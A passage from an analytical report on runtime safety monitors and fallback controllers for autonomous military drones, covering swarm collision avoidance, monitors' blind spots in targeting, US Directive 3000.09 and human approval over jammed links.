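Disturbances of this kind affect the vehicle's motion but not the measurement of its state. To account for sensor error as well, the monitor can start the calculation from every state consistent with the reading, such as all positions within a metre of the measured one.

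How much protection this buys depends on the range the designers chose. The table assumes that a vehicle 50 m from the wall is at its highest permitted speed when the backup brakes fully, and that the brakes are really 30 per cent weak:

| Weakness the designers allowed for | Highest speed at 50 m | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 m/s | Hits the wall at 5.5 m/s |
| 10 per cent | 9.5 m/s | Hits the wall at 4.5 m/s |
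| 30 per cent | 8.4 m/s | Stops at the wall |
| 50 per cent | 7.1 m/s | Stops 14 m short |

Allowing for 50 per cent would restrict the vehicle on every run, even when the brakes were fine. Engineers can use weather records to choose the range for wind, but nobody has comparable records of what a missile fragment does to a particular drone's tail. The bound for battle damage is therefore closer to a guess, and the proof doesn't cover damage beyond it.

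Measuring the error in flight would allow a tighter range. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier approach that continually estimates how an aircraft responds to its controls and aborts a test if the estimates leave set bounds. This is harder for a fallback because some faults show up only when the backup acts, such as weak brakes on a vehicle that never brakes hard.

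### Calibrating an alarm on simulated flights

Feldman and colleagues, at Stanford University, the US Air Force Academy and Edwards Air Force Base, simulate many versions of an aircraft and set an alarm so that it misses no more than a chosen share of the dangerous cases. This statistical approach doesn't prove safety for every error within a range.

One example is a test manoeuvre called a rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies full rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. Sideways acceleration must not exceed 0.5 g. Because the aircraft's exact characteristics are unknown before the test, no one can calculate in advance whether it will exceed this limit. The alarm must come at least 0.25 seconds before it does.

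They built the alarm in these steps:

1. Simulate the manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft characteristics until 50 runs have broken the limit, and keep the safe runs too.
2. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from its last three readings, which are 0.05 seconds apart.
3. Score each predicted state by whether it lies closer to the nearest unsafe example or to the nearest safe one. A low score means danger.
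4. Use the scores of the 50 unsafe runs to decide how low a score must be to set off the alarm.

The last step uses conformal prediction, which doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. If the real aircraft is going to break the limit, and is a random draw from the same population as the 50 simulated failures, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. To miss at most 10 per cent of failures, the designers set the threshold at the 46th lowest of the 50 simulated scores. The chance that the real aircraft scores at or below it is at least 46 in 51, or 90.2 per cent. In flight, the pilot sees a number between 0 and 1 and aborts if it rises above the chosen miss rate.

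Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of simulated data and tested it on 500 further simulated runs. The alarm's miss rate stayed below the promised level, and it seldom sounded on safe runs. Versions without the prediction step did worse. The only version that did better applied the known 0.5 g limit directly to the predicted acceleration. The scoring step is therefore mainly useful when the limit is too complicated to check in flight, such as one that depends on a slow structural analysis.

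The study used a simplified linear model of the aircraft with three state variables and involved no real flights. It tested only the alarm, not whether aborting would have saved the aircraft. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, so the alarm might be more useful to an automatic switch than to the pilots it was designed for.

The guarantee is also far weaker than the ones regulators ask for. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is one in 51, about 2 per cent. Guaranteeing one in a million would take about a million unsafe runs, and errors in the simulator would matter more than the number of runs long before that. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of 50 runs, so the miss rate for a particular set may be somewhat higher.

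Feldman and colleagues' results depend on the assumption that the real aircraft's characteristics come from the same distribution as those of the simulated aircraft. This is reasonable for a new aircraft whose properties engineers have roughly estimated, but not for one with a hole in its wing. The manoeuvre was also fixed in advance, whereas a learned controller chooses its own and could produce combinations that the simulations never contained.

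Adding ice and damage to the simulations would help less than it might appear to, because the miss rate is an average over all the simulated failures. If iced aircraft made up 8 per cent of those failures, an alarm could miss every one of them and still stay within the guaranteed limit of 10 per cent.

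## What happens when no manoeuvre is safe?

A fallback can fail even when its sensors and model are right, because its safety proof assumes that the vehicle has somewhere safe to go. Every backup manoeuvre described so far ends in a backup set, where the vehicle can stay indefinitely without breaking a limit. There may be no such place in a narrow valley, within range of an enemy's missiles or in a crowded swarm. Designers therefore have to choose in advance which limit the vehicle will break in those situations.

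### Room to wait

A ground robot can stop, and a multirotor drone can hover, but the drone is then holding a single point, and even a slight gust moves it away. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want either a backup controller that returns the drone to that point or a larger safe region around it. The drone can still hover only until its battery runs out.

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it needs room to circle. The radius of a level turn is

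r = v²/(g tan φ),

where v is the speed, φ the bank angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, this gives 40,000/(9.81 × 1.73), or about 2,350 m. The full circle is 4.7 km across, so a valley 4 km wide cannot hold it.

Banking at 70 degrees shrinks the circle to about 3 km, but the wings then have to carry 2.9 times the aircraft's weight, which many aircraft cannot sustain without losing speed or height. Slowing down works better, because the radius grows with the square of the speed. At 130 m/s and 60 degrees, the circle is 2 km across and fits even if the aircraft starts from the middle of the valley. The aircraft can also lose that speed by climbing. Ignoring drag, slowing from 200 to 130 m/s gains it nearly 1,200 m of height, which may lift it out of the valley.

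A monitor benefits from this only if its backup manoeuvre is a climb followed by a slower circle. If the backup is a level circle at 200 m/s, the simulated path hits a wall from every point in the valley, so the monitor keeps the drone safe by not letting it enter. If the drone is already inside, perhaps because a map update has just moved a wall, every command fails the check. The decision logic then sends the backup's command, and the drone flies into the wall. The basic simplex rule doesn't specify what to do when the backup is also unsafe.

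Designers can settle for guaranteeing safety only for a limited time, and Hobbs and colleagues cite work that does this without requiring a permanent refuge. A drone with a 30-second guarantee could fly 6 km down the valley at 200 m/s, but it would need a new safe plan before the time ran out.

### Refuges in combat

Combat can make each of these refuges dangerous. An aircraft circling at 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank repeats its path every 74 seconds. A climb avoids the terrain but may bring the aircraft out from behind the hills that hid it from radar. The route home may cross defences that the drone avoided on its way in. The proof still holds because the limits cover collisions, not enemy fire. Designers could mark threatened areas as no-fly zones, but that would shrink the backup set, and the zones would become outdated when launchers moved.

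Enemy aircraft also make collision avoidance harder. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a collision filter, one assuming that both aircraft will try to avoid each other and the other that the second aircraft will do the worst thing possible. For simulated air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, an aircraft can be sure of keeping that distance from an uncooperative one only if the two are at least 4,600 feet apart. A drone's monitor would have to assume the worst of an enemy aircraft, which could then push the drone off course by flying at it.

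A backup that always flies the same escape is also easy to anticipate. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), an Air Force design for fighters, chooses among nine manoeuvres. That makes the response harder to predict, but engineers have to verify all nine. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest comparing fallbacks by how long the backup is in control. In combat, an opponent might be able to predict the aircraft's flight during that time.

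### Is a risky backup better than none?

At least when a ground collision is imminent, it seems enough for a fallback to be better than the failure it replaces, even if it isn't safe in every sense. A pilot about to hit the ground is better off climbing, even into view of a radar.

The case for the fallback is weaker when the monitor often intervenes unnecessarily. Suppose a drone circling in a defended area is lost one time in ten, and the network would otherwise have crashed in 60 of every 100 interventions. The fallback then reduces losses from 60 to 10. If the network would have crashed in only 5, the fallback doubles losses from 5 to 10. It reduces losses only if interventions are needed more often than the fallback loses the drone.

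Auto GCAS does well on this measure because it waits until a crash is nearly certain. The wider margins that protect against bad sensors and model errors make a monitor intervene earlier, so more of its interventions are unnecessary. Unnecessary interventions may do little harm in peacetime training, but over enemy territory they could lead to the loss of the aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) argues that operators need to be able to adjust the risk settings because missions differ in what counts as a nuisance. Auto GCAS already allows this with its "norm" and "min" modes.

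Designers can also make each intervention less disruptive. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends small corrections or a switch to another working controller instead of a "safe mode" that in effect ends the mission. For a drone in a valley, this might mean switching to a simple terrain-following autopilot that continues along the route. The drone would still need an escape manoeuvre if the valley became impassable.

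### When the limits conflict

Suppose a drone is flying towards a ridge, with a geofence on its left and another aircraft on its right. Turning either way or climbing would clear the ridge, but only climbing keeps the drone inside the fence and away from the other aircraft. A monitor that checks only the distance to the ground might turn the drone left across the fence, while one that checks all the limits together would make it climb.

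The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) takes this combined approach for two hazards by joining Auto GCAS to Auto ACAS (Weber 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). Hobbs and colleagues explain that when an aircraft near the ground is on a collision course with another, such a system looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the other aircraft without flying into the terrain. If no manoeuvre does both, this description suggests that the system would give up separation from the other aircraft to stay above the ground limit. Auto ICAS doesn't cover geofences, so on its own it could cross one.

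Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a presentation from the University of Tulsa and NASA, describes NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which has separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft and geofences, and a system for forced landings. When a monitor detects a problem, it requests a manoeuvre and reports how serious the consequences would be. A component called the Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor reporting the most serious consequence. Its rules specify when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft.

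EVAA allows the aircraft to break the less serious limit. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a human pilot, who deals with the most critical problem first. If a ground collision and a geofence breach are both imminent, the system avoids the ground, may cross the fence, and then turns back. It may cross the fence even when another manoeuvre would have respected both limits, because the ground monitor selects its escape without accounting for the fence.

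Hobbs and colleagues say that an integrated system finds better manoeuvres but costs much more and takes longer to develop. Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors because they are more robust and easier to verify than a single complex one. The switch that ranks the monitors is then the hard part to verify. *Autonomy Architecture Prevents Aviation Accidents*, from Mobility Engineering Technology, describes the Moral Compass as weighing the odds of safety, whereas Hook and Skoog describe it as giving priority to the highest consequence. The difference matters if the aircraft has a small chance of hitting the ground but is almost certain to breach a border.

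Suppose the drone is too heavy to climb over the ridge in time. It must hit the ridge, cross the fence or risk hitting the other aircraft. Even an integrated system can't avoid that choice, so it needs a ranking of these outcomes, just as EVAA does. For a civil drone, crossing the fence is probably the least harmful. If the fence follows a national border, a commander might prefer to lose the drone, especially as nobody is aboard. Engineers can verify that the software follows a ranking, but someone with authority over the mission has to decide what the ranking should be.

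Both systems have flown. NASA tested EVAA with monitors whose demands conflicted, on a route with a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto ICAS completed a flight test programme in 2017 and that mid-air collisions account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. The Pentagon projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 F-16s and F-35s and eight pilots by 2040.

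The Air Force Research Laboratory names one technical obstacle to fielding Auto ICAS, the lack of a fast, encrypted data link for sharing position, speed and altitude between aircraft. Aviation Week's undated *Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16* also quotes a Lockheed Martin manager who said there was no official requirement for the system. Even with the link, Auto ICAS would not receive this data from enemy aircraft.

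### Why safe pairs do not make a safe group

The difficulty grows when many drones fly together, because each one adds a limit for all its neighbours. Choi and colleagues show with three simulated air taxis that respecting the limit for every pair is not enough. The first flies at 110 knots. The second approaches at the same speed from 1.3 km ahead and 0.3 km to the left, and the third comes the other way at 60 knots, from 1.3 km ahead and 0.6 km to the right. From these starting states, any two of the aircraft could avoid each other. With all three present, they come too close even though all are trying to keep apart, because a turn that avoids one neighbour can bring an aircraft closer to the other.

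Engineers call such a region a "leaky corner". It lies inside every pair's safe set but outside the group's safe set. Finding it exactly requires calculating a safe set for all three aircraft at once. The calculation for a pair has five variables and took less than an hour on a graphics processor, but three aircraft need nine variables. On a grid with 50 values per variable, the extra four would multiply the work by about six million, which turns one hour into roughly 700 years.

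Choi and colleagues therefore look for conditions that avoid the corner. They prove that an aircraft can stay safe if at most one neighbour is so close that the two must cooperate to stay safely apart, and all the others are far enough away that it can avoid them whatever they do. The proof covers only that one aircraft's safety and does not guarantee that its neighbours can manoeuvre without interfering with one another.

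Safety guarantees between pairs do extend to the whole group under stronger assumptions. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), each vehicle obeys one limit for each neighbour. The limits are symmetrical, so vehicles A and B share the same one. If every vehicle obeys all its limits, every pair is safe, and so is the group. The proof assumes that each vehicle can obey all its limits at once, and this assumption fails in a leaky corner.

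A central computer can choose all the commands together. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) compared this approach with giving each spacecraft its own safety filter. In randomised simulations, the separate filters failed to keep the group safe in some cases, but the paper found no such failures under central control. Central control would give a military swarm a single point of failure and make it depend heavily on its radio links.

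### What happens in a crowd

Choi and colleagues trained networks to avoid entering crowds in the first place. During training, a network lost points when several neighbours came within the distance at which their limits might conflict. In flight, a filter corrected its commands, dealing with the most urgent neighbour first. They compared the method with two others on simulated quadrotors, after training all the networks with four drones. The table gives the share of recorded data in which drones were too close, over 25 runs:

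| Method | 4 drones | 8 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function learned in training | 0.04% | 9.1% |
| Barrier function from an earlier formula | 0% | 8.8% |
| Crowd-avoiding network with urgency filter | 0% | 0% |

The air taxis were harder to protect, probably in part because they cannot fly slower than 30 m/s. Even with the full method, eight aircraft merging into one corridor were too close 0.021 per cent of the time, and 16 aircraft on crossing routes 0.056 per cent. Without the crowding penalty in training, the crossing-route figure rose to 0.129 per cent. The fallback's safety therefore depends partly on what the network learned, which weakens the main attraction of the simplex design, that safety can be proved without relying on the network.

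Vehicles that can stop allow a simpler rule. In Horaira (2026), *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures*, each simulated drone stays on its own side of a line halfway between itself and each neighbour. If the centres of two drones are 4 m apart and each drone has a radius of 0.5 m, each may move up to 1.5 m towards the other, so at worst they touch. Horaira adds a buffer for errors in the drones' movement and proves that no drones collide, regardless of how many there are or how many drop out, as long as every drone has a permitted position to move to.

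A drone outside its neighbours' buffers can always stay safely where it is. The proof no longer holds when movement errors push drones into the buffers during a dense jam, where there may be no permitted position left. The filter then chooses the least bad of staying put, moving to the best point it has found and backing away. Under Horaira's controller, drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 simulated runs. The simulation assumed that the drones measured one another's positions exactly.

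Crowding also depends on the task. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026) compares three behaviours under the same safety controller. With 100 robots, a swarm drawn towards a light had about 37,000 contacts, while one that circled the light had about 350. With ten robots, however, the swarm with no light to follow had 25 contacts and the other two had none. Robots that followed the light tended to travel in the same direction, so they seldom met head-on. A failure rate measured on one mission may therefore not predict the rate on another.

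### When the links fail

Drones that rely on radio to locate their neighbours may act on old information. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026) measures the effect in simulated swarms with a barrier-function filter. When neighbours' data arrived at intervals of up to 125 milliseconds, no drones collided in 250 runs. At 250 milliseconds, a swarm of 50 lost half its drones. A learned predictor that compensated for the delay prevented all of those collisions, and it kept 91 per cent of a 100-strong swarm collision-free at 500 milliseconds. But the predictor added small errors of its own, and at 125 milliseconds 0.4 per cent of the 50-strong swarm collided when using it, compared with none without it.

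Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 papers on swarms and multi-robot systems and found that only 1 per cent tested more than three drones outdoors. Their own test used eight quadrotors. Twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the box to the others. If a drone's box overlapped one it had received, the drone braked and hovered until the ground station cleared it to continue.

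To test this, the researchers ordered all the drones to the same point in the air. The system detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, and prevented them all. If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

About 60 per cent of the expected messages arrived. A drone that missed a neighbour's message detected no danger from that neighbour until a later one got through. Phillips and colleagues calculate that the chance of losing five messages in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, and recommend choosing the timing so that five messages fit into the warning period. The calculation assumes that each loss is independent, but a jammer blocks all five messages at once, and the drones would then detect no danger from each other.

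They also found that radio, rather than computing power, limits the size of the swarm. Each drone's computer could in theory check nearly 4,000 drones, but the shared radio channel would become overloaded long before that.

If drones hover whenever they stop hearing from a neighbour, a jammer could halt the whole swarm, and fixed-wing drones can't hover. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) proposes a method that uses no radio, partly because of the risk of jamming and spoofing. Each robot has a contingency path, and dividing planes between the robots keep those paths apart. Schildbach proves that if every robot has a safe plan now, each will have one at the next step too, and demonstrates the method in two simulations. The robots still need to know where their neighbours are, so they would depend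 on cameras or other sensors.

*Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (2019) builds a barrier function around an evasive manoeuvre chosen by an engineer. The aircraft don't have to send one another their control commands, which reduces the traffic a jammer can disrupt, but they still share some information. In simulation, 20 aircraft kept the minimum distance throughout.

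## Which mistakes break no rule the monitor can check?

The monitor cannot catch a mistake that leaves the vehicle within all of its limits, such as when a drone flies normally but strikes the wrong target. The fallbacks in the two previous sections fail because their data is wrong or because no manoeuvre is safe. Here the data is right and a safe manoeuvre exists, but nothing triggers it. This is probably the largest of the three gaps, since much of what can go wrong on a battlefield has nothing to do with altitude or separation.

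### A strike within every limit

Suppose a commander wants to stop ammunition from reaching an artillery battery. A reconnaissance aircraft photographs soldiers loading shells into a truck, and at 14:00 the commander sends a drone to destroy it. The drone may strike only inside a marked area of 4 km by 3 km, and only until 14:30. The enemy jams the drone's radio link on the way. By the time the drone finds the truck at 14:20, the soldiers have unloaded the shells and filled the truck with wounded.

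| Limit | Requirement | Reading at 14:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | At least 150 m | 400 m |
| Fuel left after the flight home | At least 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Distance inside the edge of the marked area | At least 200 m | 1,100 m |
| Distance from friendly aircraft | At least 30 m | 900 m |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:20 |

Every reading is accurate, so the monitor lets the strike go ahead. The backup, which turns away and flies home, would have worked at any point.

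The learned controller also correctly identified the truck it was assigned to find. Only the truck's use has changed, so a network better at recognising trucks would have struck it with more confidence.

A human observer might have noticed stretchers, or crates stacked beside the road. The law of war protects wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting, but how far that protects an unmarked military truck depends on details, such as whether it is also still carrying shells. Destroying the truck clearly doesn't serve the commander's purpose, though, because the ammunition is no longer on it.

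### Why the limit is so hard to write

The height limit is easy to put into numbers because the drone must stay at or above 150 m. No instrument on the drone measures whether a truck is carrying wounded people, so the monitor cannot check for them in the same way.

Designers could train a second network to look for stretchers and use its output as the limit. The monitor would then depend on learned perception, the kind of component the fallback is supposed to guard against. It would probably also use the same camera as the learned controller, which brings back the problem of shared sensors.

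The simplex architecture also relies on a command being much easier to check than to choose. Judging whether a truck is a proper target takes roughly the same understanding as choosing the target, so most of that advantage disappears.

A rule about wounded soldiers would also cover only one of many changes. The driver might be trying to surrender, refugees might have climbed aboard, or a ceasefire might have begun at 14:15. Engineers can write a rule for each change once somebody has thought of it.

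The backup is easier to design here than in flight, because holding fire works from almost any state until the drone releases its weapon, and no simulation is needed to show that. After release it may be too late. An unguided bomb dropped from 2,000 m falls for about 20 seconds, and nobody can call it back. But if the shells are still on the truck, holding fire lets them reach the guns.

### A monitor for the mission plan

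One response is to add monitors above flight control. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describes Schierman's framework for unmanned fleets, which has a monitor at each of four levels, the highest being the software that divides the mission among the aircraft.

Each monitor checks an assume-guarantee contract, described earlier. At the lowest level, this is a numerical bound on how far the aircraft may stray from its commanded attitude. Higher-level decisions are often discrete, and Schierman suggests writing some of their contracts in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events that uses operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

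A mission rule might forbid a strike until an operator has confirmed the target. The standard "until" operator also requires the confirmation to arrive eventually, so a drone that never received confirmation and flew home without striking would break the rule. Engineers need a weaker version that lets the drone wait forever.

A mission monitor of this kind would catch mistakes that a flight monitor can't, such as a drone that strikes before confirmation or two drones that attack the same truck. It would not help the wounded, because the drone received its target, flew to the area, found the truck and attacked, all in the right order. The software recorded the target as confirmed at 14:00, and nothing has changed that record since. Schierman's team worked out example contracts for the lower levels but left the mission contract's contents open, perhaps because they depend so much on the mission.

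The framework also assumes that the aircraft negotiate the plan among themselves by radio, so jamming would cut off some of the top monitor's information.

The mistake may also happen before the drone receives its orders. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and directs strikes should itself count as an autonomous weapon. If such software had chosen the truck, every monitor on the drone would check only how well the drone carried out a bad order.

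### Limits on area, time and weapons

Designers can instead have the monitor limit the harm from a wrong choice of target, without judging the target itself. The commander sets an area, a time window and a number of weapons, all of which the monitor can check. A drone with two bombs can make at most two wrong strikes, however badly its network performs. Like the simplex proof, this limit holds without any assumption about the learned controller.

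The bound applies to each drone separately, so a hundred such drones could make 200 wrong strikes. They would probably all run the same network, so one flaw in it could affect many of them on the same day.

An area limit leaves it to the commander to choose a place where a wrong target is unlikely. This works well in open sea that contains only enemy warships, but in a town, almost any area large enough to be useful contains something nobody wants to hit.

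The time limit matters because the commander's information goes out of date. If trucks near the front changed their use at random once every ten hours on average (an invented figure), the information would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time after 20 minutes and about 33 per cent of the time after four hours. A short limit doesn't show whether a truck is carrying wounded, but it makes it less likely that the truck's use has changed since the commander chose it.

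### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy relies heavily on limits like these. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers both autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

The directive requires testing, training and doctrine that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within time, area and other constraints that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. A runtime monitor that stops the attack when the drone leaves its area or runs out of time would be a natural way to comply, though the directive does not prescribe one.

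It is less clear whether this rule protects the wounded. On a narrow reading, the constraints are limits such as time and area. The drone met all of them, so nothing required it to stop. On a broader reading, the drone should have stopped, because a strike that no longer serves the commander's purpose does not fit the commander's intentions. But the drone had no way to detect that the strike no longer served that purpose.

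The directive's definitions suggest that its drafters were worried about cases like this one. They list unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, and they define an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The strike on the truck would arguably qualify, because the commander never meant to attack wounded men. Under the directive, the military should reduce such strikes to acceptable levels while still meeting its objectives, but it need not eliminate them.

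Much of the protection comes before the weapon enters service. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, they check that its targeting logic and intended use account for the risk to non-targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

The drone in the example might not need the reviews, because an operator selected that particular truck. That makes the weapon semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. If the order had been to destroy any ammunition truck in the area, the drone would have counted as autonomous, because the operator would have specified only a general class of targets. The rule about ending an engagement applies in both cases.

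Retraining is also harder under the directive than under the simplex argument, whose proof still holds when the network is replaced. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it substantially outside what officials approved. Developers must also test any change made after initial operational testing to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features.

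Before fielding, the reviewers must confirm that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the environment, the input data or the weapon's use. Monitoring might catch a pattern, such as the enemy routinely moving casualties in ammunition trucks, though too late to save the first truck. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that monitoring always happens. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The sample was small and included tools that are not weapons, and some projects were at an early stage.

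### Has the directive been revised?

The Pentagon had apparently not updated its directive on autonomous weapons by early December 2026. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered it to do so within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review the directive every year after that. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest version to January 2023. There seems to be no public report of a newer one, although the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it.

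The direction of the revision is also unsettled. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the yearly reviews under NSPM-11 are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense that he worried a rapid update could compress testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and he asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks (Gallego, 2026).

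A Senate bill would add requirements that weapons allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Weapons would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, which could help investigators work out why a drone struck a truck full of wounded. A House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It would then cover some of the software that Bondar and Mande are concerned about.

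### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Designers can also try to detect situations unlike anything in the training data. A detector scores how far each camera image lies from the training images, and the drone holds fire if the score passes a threshold. This needs no rule about wounded soldiers or any other particular case, which makes it attractive for situations that nobody foresaw.

The detector would probably not flag the truck. It measures how unusual an image is, and the training data presumably contained thousands of covered trucks. A covered truck with wounded people inside looks much like one with shells inside. Fresh snow or drifting smoke could raise the detector's score without changing anything that matters to the decision.

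There appears to be no published error rate for a detector of this kind on an armed drone. The closest examples are the alarm that Feldman and colleagues tested only in simulation and Lockheed Martin's algorithms on the X-62A, which have no published results. Any measured miss rate would also cover only the kinds of surprise the testers thought of, so the rate for other kinds would remain unknown.

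Even a fairly good detector would raise mostly false alarms, because most situations are as expected. Suppose that 1 in 100 strikes involves a target whose situation has changed in a way that matters, and that the detector catches 80 per cent of those while raising a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented, and generous for cases like the truck. In 10,000 planned strikes:

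| | Situation has changed | Situation is as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 |

About six in seven alarms would be false. A drone that could not consult anyone would abandon 495 sound strikes to avoid 80 wrong ones, and would still make 20 wrong ones. Many commanders would accept that in a quiet week, but a commander whose troops are under attack might raise the threshold until the detector caught very few wrong strikes.

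### Asking a person

Human approval is the most direct way to catch such mistakes, since a person may understand what the stretchers mean, but it depends on a working communications link. Bondar and Mande call this link the one critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, because electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it.

The curve of the Earth alone can cause trouble. Over flat ground, a radio signal reaches roughly

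4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres,

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a 10 m mast, an operator can reach a drone at 400 m from about 95 km away. If the drone drops to 100 m to avoid radar, the range falls to about 54 km. A drone attacking a target 60 km away at that height, flying at 50 m/s, would be out of contact for the last two minutes, which is when the operator most needs to see the truck. A relay aircraft or a satellite link would close this gap, but an enemy can jam those too.

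The designers then have to decide what a drone without a link does. If it holds fire, it complies with the directive's requirement to end the engagement or ask, but the enemy can stop every strike with a jammer. If it strikes anyway, nobody has approved the strike in the current circumstances. If it relies on an approval given before the link failed, that approval may be out of date, as it was at 14:20, and protection against this again depends mostly on the time limit.

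Approval also takes people. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone needs three to six people, and drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. An operator who approves strikes for 20 drones at once has much less time to notice a stretcher. The operator might also see nothing wrong if the camera shows only a canvas cover.

### Monitors built on foundation models

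Foundation models are large networks trained on very broad data and used for many different tasks. Some can describe images in words. Such a model might describe the drone's video as showing two people carrying a third towards the truck, even if no engineer had written a rule about wounded soldiers. Of all the replies, this one comes closest to supplying the missing judgement.

An October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, proposes using foundation models to help turn sensor data into a symbolic world model, but not to control the vehicle. A symbolic world model is an explicit record of objects, their properties and how they relate to one another. Ordinary software could then check rules against that record. A strict interface between the foundation model and this software would require each label, such as "pedestrian", to come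 with the model's evidence, its uncertainty, the time and place for which the claim holds, and the conditions under which its predictions are reliable. When those conditions fail, the model should report "unknown".

For the drone, the record might contain a truck and two people carrying a third, seen eight seconds ago with 70 per cent confidence. A rule could forbid a strike if anyone has carried a person to the target since its approval, or if the system can't tell whether anyone has. This is better than a network that outputs only "truck", but somebody still had to write the rule, and it fails if the soldiers put the person in the truck before the drone arrived.

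The agenda treats the models as assistants whose output other software must check wherever engineers can formally specify a correct answer. Engineers can do this for the height of a hill but largely can't for whether a particular truck is still a proper target, so the independent check is missing where the drone needs it most. The agenda also acknowledges that the match between physical observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments, and that perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty.

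The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, considers the most advanced AI models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

A monitor that can only stop strikes, never start them, doesn't need to be as reliable as a weapon. If a drone has orders to attack one truck and otherwise fly home, it would have made every strike the veto allows even without the veto. Even a terrible veto model can therefore waste missions but can't add a wrong strike. This no longer holds if the drone may look for another target after a veto, since the second target could be worse than the first. The argument also weakens if commanders send drones on riskier missions because they trust the veto. An enemy who learned of the veto could also trigger it to protect ammunition trucks by carrying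 an occupied stretcher past them.

### Does a fallback meet the demands of mission command?

Armies have long had the same problem with people. An order that made sense at 14:00 may be wrong by 14:20, when the subordinate who received it may be out of contact. Under mission command, a doctrine that many Western armies follow, the commander explains the purpose of an order and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. They are supposed to recognise when the plan no longer fits the situation and act on the purpose instead.

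A lieutenant ordered to destroy the ammunition truck might see the wounded and hold fire. The lieutenant might then look for the shells beside the road, remembering that the order was meant to stop them. A fallback could hold fire if something triggered it, but it has no way to recall the order's purpose and look for the shells.

There is still a reasonable case for counting a fallback as an answer. Commanders never rely on soldiers' judgement alone. They also set boundaries, times and rules about when soldiers may fire, partly because tired and frightened people judge badly. A monitor enforces boundaries and times more reliably than a soldier. A commander who knows exactly which limits will hold can also choose missions in which little else matters, such as attacking warships within the next half hour in a stretch of sea with no other ships. The drone needs little judgement of its own if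 the commander's judgement will stay valid until the strike.

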